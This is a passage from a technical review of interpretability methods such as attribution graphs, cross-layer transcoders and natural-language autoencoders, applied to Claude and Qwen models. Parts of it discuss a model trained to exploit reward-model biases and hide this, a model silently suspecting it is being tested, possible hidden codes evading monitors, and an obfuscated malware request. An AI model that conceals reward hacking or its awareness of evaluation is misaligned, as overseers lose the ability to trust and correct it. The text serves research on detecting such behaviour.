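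Length is also a problem when many features are active. The hand-written labels in McCann's data average three words. At that length, the 384 descriptions for a single token in Pythia 160M would total about 1,150 words, compared with about 11,500 at 30 words each.

One reply is that each feature could have a short headline for people and a full set of conditions underneath. The simulator would always use the conditions, and a person would open them only when needed. Some features in McCann's data already have notes under the label, such as "scientific contexts" for one of the plural-noun features. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes containing qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". McCann points out that a pipeline that keeps only the headline loses this information.

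Layering works well for exceptions. For the feature described as words that start with S, except "short", an interface could show the exception only when the word is "short". Layering works less well for the ten "she" features, because a reader can't tell them apart by their headlines and would have to open all ten entries. A successful substitution test would show only that the full entries were accurate enough, so someone reading just the headlines would be following a simplified account. That may be acceptable to a person who is investigating one output and can open the entries for the few features that seem to matter. Someone checking a whole passage would find it much harder to know which entries to open.

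## Following described features through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of described features doesn't show which features matter for an output or how they are connected. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that tries to show both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features fired on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

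The descriptions in these graphs are only labels, unlike those in the Pythia experiment. An encoder computes every activation value, so the graphs can't show whether text could replace the encoder. They are relevant to the third condition for a readable account, that a reader who already has the correct activations can follow how one feature leads to another.

### One transcoder for all the layers

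An ordinary transcoder replaces one feedforward layer. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of them together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feedforward output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

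Here $x^{\ell}$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activation values of the features that read from that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the layer's feedforward output. JumpReLU sets values below a feature's threshold to zero.

This design makes the account shorter, because models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needs Copenhagen features only in the first layer. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. That is fewer than the 384 descriptions per token estimated earlier for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

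The dictionary is still far from exact. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for an 18-layer research model that Anthropic also studied. When the researchers replaced all the feedforward layers of the 18-layer model with the dictionary, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens, because the test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

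### From the substitute to a graph

A substitute that agrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular output, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each feedforward output and its reconstruction, and add the difference back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors at their values from the original run. The result, called the local replacement model, produces outputs identical to the original's on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match for any dictionary, even a random one, so it isn't evidence that the features are good.

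Once these quantities are fixed, the contribution of one feature to a later one is a product, much like the one that Dunefsky and colleagues calculate for ordinary transcoders:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation value of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from source to target, including those through attention heads. A feature's total input before the threshold is the sum of the contributions it receives, which can come from other features, prompt tokens or error terms. Error terms have no inputs of their own, so a reader cannot trace a path back past one.

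A full graph can have millions of connections, and most of them hardly matter. This invented example, with only a few, shows how the researchers decide what to keep:

| Target | Contributions it receives |
|---|---|
| the output "Austin" | "Texas" 5, "say a capital" 3, error 2 |
| "Texas" | the token "Dallas" 6, the token "state" 2, error 2 |
| "say a capital" | the token "capital" 9, error 1 |

They convert each row to shares, ignoring minus signs, and multiply the shares along each path. "Dallas" provides 60% of the input to "Texas", which provides 50% of the input to "Austin", so the influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 0.30. The influence of "capital" is 0.27 and that of "state" is 0.10. The error terms account for the remaining 0.33.

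Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of error. The replacement score is the share of influence that begins in the prompt's tokens, which is 0.67 here. The completeness score measures how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error term, giving more weight to influential nodes. It would be a little over 0.8 here.

Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt about an invented acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

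### Labels and groups

People then label each remaining feature by looking at the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its connections in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels, but found human ones more reliable.

The researchers also put related features into groups. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features that represent the word "digital" in different cases and contexts fire on "Digital". Only the first letter matters for this acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the kinds of group they needed. The groups therefore depend on the researcher's judgment as well as the prompt. The simple diagrams in the two papers show these groups instead of individual features.

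Grouping features discards whatever they don't share. One of the "Texas" features in the example below responds to text about law and government in Texas. That detail makes no difference on the example prompt, but it could on another.

Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers studied how Haiku adds two numbers, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. In fact, it responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, few enough to plot the feature on all of them. They expect the problem to be worse for concepts like the many shades of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

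### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then promote "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features and partly directly. The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which are the shortcut.

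Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route on Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups first, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

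The researchers then built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some required activating the new features more strongly.

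The swap is a good test of the label as well as the graph. If the group labelled "Texas" had represented cowboys or oil, replacing it with "California" probably would not have made the model name California's capital. This result is much better than that of Huang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, where neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to a concept usually had no more effect than random ones. However, the comparison favours Anthropic's method, because its researchers had already used the graph to find features that mattered on this prompt.

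### How often a graph explains the output

Anthropic's examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this share is hard to measure precisely. They also say that even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms are one reason for the failures. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error terms. On the same prompt, ordinary transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference. If error supplies 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. In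 another pair of graphs, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

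Later dictionaries are somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer within a fixed total. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902, with 360 active features per token in both cases. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 50%, because the prompts came from the tasks under study and nothing indicates that they excluded confident predictions, as Anthropic's did.

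A graph can also miss features that matter because they are inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, Haiku replies partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but an ordinary graph shows only active features. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". A list that described only active features would also leave them out, however accurate the descriptions were.

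Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours. Testing the result can take longer. Each graph explains one output token, so reading separate graphs for a 64-token passage would take 64 to 128 hours at one to two hours each. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to produce the labelled groups automatically, which would shorten the work.

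### Reusing what one graph shows

Researchers would also have less work if a connection found on one prompt held on others. Part of each connection does hold, because the direct weights between features on the same token are the same for every prompt, as in ordinary transcoders. In principle, a researcher could list these weights once and reuse them.

In practice, many of these weights mean nothing. With millions of features writing to the same vector, almost any two have some connection, even if they never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights with activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. They reduced the problem by multiplying the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how the two fire together:

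$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But this measure misses inhibition, because two features are rarely active together if one reliably suppresses the other.

The weights were easiest to read for addition, where the researchers kept only the features that fire on sums. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed one that promotes numbers ending in 5. Ordinary language was harder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, so a reader who had understood one prompt would meet different features on the next.

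### Explaining where attention looks

Like Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the original graphs don't explain why an attention head attends where it does. For some prompts, that leaves out the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows only that Haiku answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt.

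Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. Before the final normalization, the score that decides how strongly a head attends from one token to another is a product of the two tokens' vectors. If an SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

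$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\;v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $x_q$ belongs to the token that attends, and $x_k$ to the token it attends to. The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ are feature directions, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. With 50 active features on each token, each head has 2,500 feature pairs, so a reader looks only at the largest.

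For the "Sally" prompt, some of the largest terms involve features on the first "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the scores of selected heads, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed how Haiku answered.

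Transcoder features in distant layers can connect through a huge number of combinations of attention heads. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues built the new graphs with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans a single layer. The drawback is that connections through feedforward layers again change with the input. The feature pairs also explain a head's score for one token at a time, but its final attention pattern depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another method for splitting attention scores into readable components, which can also measure how much of a score the components leave unexplained.

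### A failed attempt on GPT-2 small

In an undated LessWrong post, David Udell describes an attempt to explain ordinary GPT-2 small predictions using connections between SAE features. His project used an algorithm that Marks and colleagues published in 2024. It gives each feature a score of

$$f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

where $f$ is the feature's activation value and $L$ is the loss, which estimates how much the feature contributed to the loss. A similar calculation estimates how much of that contribution passed through each later feature.

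Udell examined the highest-scoring feature on each of five prompts. He argued that if that feature made no sense, nothing further back could make the explanation understandable.

| Prompt | GPT-2's top token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" | various last names for Michaels |
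| "Make America Great" | "Again" | capitalized transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" | code |

He counted the parenthesis and "question" features as correct, though the "Michael" feature arguably deserves partial credit. He then examined the three features that had most strongly affected each of the two correct ones. In both cases, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations, and some of the same features appeared for both prompts. None of them helped explain why GPT-2 would close a parenthesis or complete a line from *Hamlet*.

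The algorithm had done better on narrower tasks. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Marks and colleagues found circuits of about 100 features that explain most of how Pythia 70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. But the circuits they interpreted were smaller and reproduced only about a fifth of this behaviour on their own (a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means full reproduction).

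Udell blames SAEs that each describe one layer, and thinks Anthropic's graphs work because their features cross layers. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Anthropic also used a much larger model, far more features and a lot of human labelling. The later graphs by Kamath and colleagues are evidence against Udell's explanation, because they use single-layer SAEs and still show readable steps in Haiku. Udell's five prompts on one small model show that recognisable features may have unreadable connections, but they can't show that the approach fails in general.

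### Whether the graph describes the original model

A graph describes the substitute model. Two systems can give the same outputs by different means, as a table of sums and a rule for adding do, so a match on the prompt doesn't show that Haiku takes the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, and that its design changes the order of events. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, though the original model may perform it.

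Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the substitute to a model organism in biology, where conclusions about one species depend on its assumed similarity to another. They also give the best reply to the objection, which is that the researchers in the Dallas experiment changed the transcoder's features but read the result from Haiku's own output. If the graph had been wrong about Haiku, "Sacramento" would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the changed features still belong to the transcoder.

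Interventions are stronger evidence for some steps than for others. When attention is fixed, a direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The informative results are effects further along, such as that of "Dallas" on the final answer. The researchers could also choose the strength and layer of each intervention. They often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

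The addition experiments show how coarse the predictions can be. Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, it output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs usually rank influences correctly. In another test, they made the same small change in the 18-layer model and its local replacement model. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged over further layers, especially in size. A path of one or two steps is therefore much more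 reliable than a long one.

The features may also not correspond to anything in the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. These made up a small part of most dictionaries but around half of all activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs. They helped to reconstruct the original layer's output but did not match how that output responds to small changes in the layer's input.

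Shabalin and Piotrowski then replaced the transcoders with the most active neurons, followed by one trained linear map. The altered model's predictions were closer to the original's than they had been with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was higher. So some of what transcoders learn seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

These results come from open models, and at least the graph comparisons used transcoders that each replace one layer, so the results may not apply to Haiku. Describing neurons instead would also be difficult. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones mix several meanings, so a description that fits a neuron's strongest activations would often be wrong at ordinary strengths.

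## Replacing the feature dictionary with free text

All the methods so far describe features from a fixed dictionary, and the rewriting experiments failed largely because the simulator could not identify which features were active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method that has no dictionary. The method trains one language model to describe a single activation vector in a few short paragraphs, and another to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone.

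### From activation to text and back

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the researchers put the activation vector $h$ where that token's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and returns an estimate of $h$. Training reduces the average squared error:

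$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The researchers report this error as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\big]}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Activations are first scaled to length 1, so the text doesn't have to convey their original length. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Two vectors of length 1 with a squared distance of 0.15 are about 22 degrees apart.

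The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

At first this did not work. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had not been trained on inputs with a later-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both parts a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to complete the dynasty's name and the text's formal chronicle style. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions therefore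 began as one model's guesses about what another model might be computing, and their style persisted through later training.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. A penalty helps to prevent this. Šekrst and Geld explain that it grows with the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. With both the warm start and the penalty, the NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each NLA covers one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

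### One passage instead of 131,072 judgements

A simulator for the Gemma 2 9B dictionary has to judge 131,072 features on every token. The reconstructor instead reads one passage and returns one vector, so it doesn't matter how rare any particular feature is.

This accuracy is in the same range as that of large SAEs. A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts that an SAE with 32 active features explains about 58% of the variance if it has 131,072 features and 70% if it has 16 million. The comparison is rough because the models, layers and scaling all differ, but English text does not look like an obviously worse code than a large dictionary.

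An SAE feature has the same description in every passage, whereas the verbalizer generates a new description from each activation. Someone therefore has to run the original model first to get the activations, and the descriptions can't replace any part of the model's computation.

Unlike a feature dictionary, free text has no list of possible entries, so recall and precision have no exact meaning. The same activation can produce a different description each time. Free text also has no equivalent of the fixed weights between transcoder features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses.

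Free text has an advantage over a feature dictionary because it can name things no dictionary contains. In one test, automated investigators examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the models that grade outputs during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An SAE trained on general text had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions often labelled the habits as reward-model biases, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned the subject. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on a fictional study of these biases, so some of what it wrote may have come from what it learned from that study and not from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained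 at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned the individual biases but not the general idea.

The descriptions take a long time to read. At about 500 tokens per activation, a 64-token passage would need 32,000 tokens of description for a single layer.

### Putting the text back into the model

Editing the descriptions gives the best evidence that they affect the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, it already represents possible rhymes for the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same first line, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit".

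The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference and added it to the model's activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

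This method does not test whether the reconstruction could replace the activation, because the original activation stays in place and any error the two reconstructions share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The researchers also ran that stricter test, replacing the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited text. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Even in Haiku, the replacement affected only one token and kept the original vector's length.

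Nobody seems to have published how much the loss rises when unedited NLA reconstructions replace a model's activations throughout a passage. It can't be calculated from the FVE, because later layers may depend heavily on a small part of the vector. Suppose an activation is (0.99, 0.14) and the second number decides which word comes next. A reconstruction of (1, 0) has a squared error of only 0.02, but it loses the information that decides the next word. Predictions can also improve while reconstruction error rises, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found when they replaced transcoders with neurons.

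A different edit gives some evidence that the descriptions capture more than the words the model is about to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always answered with an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and added the resulting difference to the activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the answer, but argue that it could equally represent the instructions. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

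### Hidden codes and invented details

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, in which the word choices or punctuation of ordinary-looking English carry information that people would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE. Shortening them to two or three sentences caused a large drop, but shortening also removes real content.

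Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same in a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. A model that had not trained with the pair rewrote each description without changing its meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as substituting a different activation's description would. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. One rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and these rewrites can't be identified from the text. So a small part of the signal may still depend on particular wording, but most of it is in the meaning of the description.

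The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat throughout training. The NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records had the broad theme right but wrongly included a reference to a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". In general, claims about themes are more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific claims by another method.

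They also compared the descriptions with the SAE features active on the same tokens and generally found strong agreement. But SAE features tend to be broader than the claims in the descriptions. For example, if a description named a particular Korean king, a feature for Korean history would support the theme but wouldn't show that the king was in the text.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

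Chalnev independently developed a very similar method and reported it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Chalnev used Qwen3 8B and descriptions of up to 128 tokens. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, turned it back into a vector and looked for the closest match among the originals. The correct activation was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time.

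Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so almost any distinctive detail is enough. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are both wrong, but the description is still specific enough to distinguish the activation from 999 others on unrelated subjects.

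A lot of information was missing, too. Chalnev asked GPT-5 to answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. These are the results for the last token:

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the text positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
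| What gender is the person in the biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is the text in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on multilingual text raised the language result to 78.5%. For sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, although a probe could read the first digit from the same activations every time.

Šekrst and Geld make the underlying argument in general terms by dividing a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what the activation does. Suppose a state is described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far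 as the new words moved the vector. Reconstruction error measures the distance between vectors, so a description with a false claim can score as well as one with a true claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some contrary evidence. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the passage also increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is what one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing with it.

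Denamganaï tested the distinction by using the reconstructor to compare pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the true activation won. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the original, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

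The angles explain why. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

which is an increase of only 0.06 degrees. The average increases that Denamganaï measured follow the same pattern:

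| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim true | 1.78° |
| Description of a different activation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words thus did more damage than a false one in nearly the same words.

The test covered one NLA and a small sample, and it may understate what the reconstructor can do. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but NLA descriptions contain many false claims. In some comparisons, the claim was probably false even before it was altered, so the comparison included no true version. Still, anyone could check these claims against the conversation, whereas a person who wants to know what the model intends has no such check and gets little help from the reconstruction score.

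Anthropic uses NLAs for questions like this, including whether a model suspects it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned the suspicion in its output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measure, and steering the model towards the suspicion raised it. Šekrst and Geld agree that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they object that a representation of how artificial the prompt looks would respond the same way, so the results don't show that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description.

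### How much the passage's own words explain

A verbalizer may be able to reach a high FVE without describing any of the model's processing. The model and the text so far completely determine an activation, so a verbalizer that copied out the whole text would allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete copying by using passages longer than the descriptions, but they do find descriptions that quote sentences word for word.

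Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well activations can be reconstructed from copied text alone. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3 8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage and no description. Its FVE was 0.64. An NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA, which receives one activation. The 0.64 isn't directly comparable to the 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude models, but it shows that a score in that range is weak evidence that the text describes anything about the model's thinking.

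Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have the same weakness. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, many of their apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle infers the nearby words and paraphrases them.

However, some of what an NLA writes goes beyond what the model will readily report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently put into words clues in the activations that the model did not use when asked directly.

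### Training for more useful descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked scores on such tests during training. All of the scores improved over the first 100 of 500 steps. Two then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written, and the other whether they named a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had just solved without writing out its steps. This is good evidence for the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe, because the text became less useful on these two tests as the training objective improved.

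They tried four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer sees activations from 28 layers instead of one, because some information is easier to read at other depths.
- It also sees a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens.
- In the last 50 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards claims that are correct and penalizes those that are false.
- Separately, they trained an NLA on the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, which makes long transcripts cheaper to cover.

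The first three together beat the ordinary NLA on most of the tests. The reward for correct claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but its timing mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by becoming vague, since vague text, as with feature descriptions, is harder to show to be wrong. For example, it described an announcement from a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement".

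None of the changes made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect the model.

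### Verbalizing feature directions

Free-text methods can also be used with a dictionary. A verbalizer that can describe a whole activation might also be able to describe the direction of a single SAE feature. The trained description writers covered earlier learn to do this from labelled features or from rewards based on whether a feature fires. An NLA would need no labels, but it trains only on complete activations, of which a feature direction is just one component.

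In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested how four released NLAs describe vectors that no model produced directly. They used word analogies, such as adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the most informative token position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizers thus respond sensibly to the parts of a vector.

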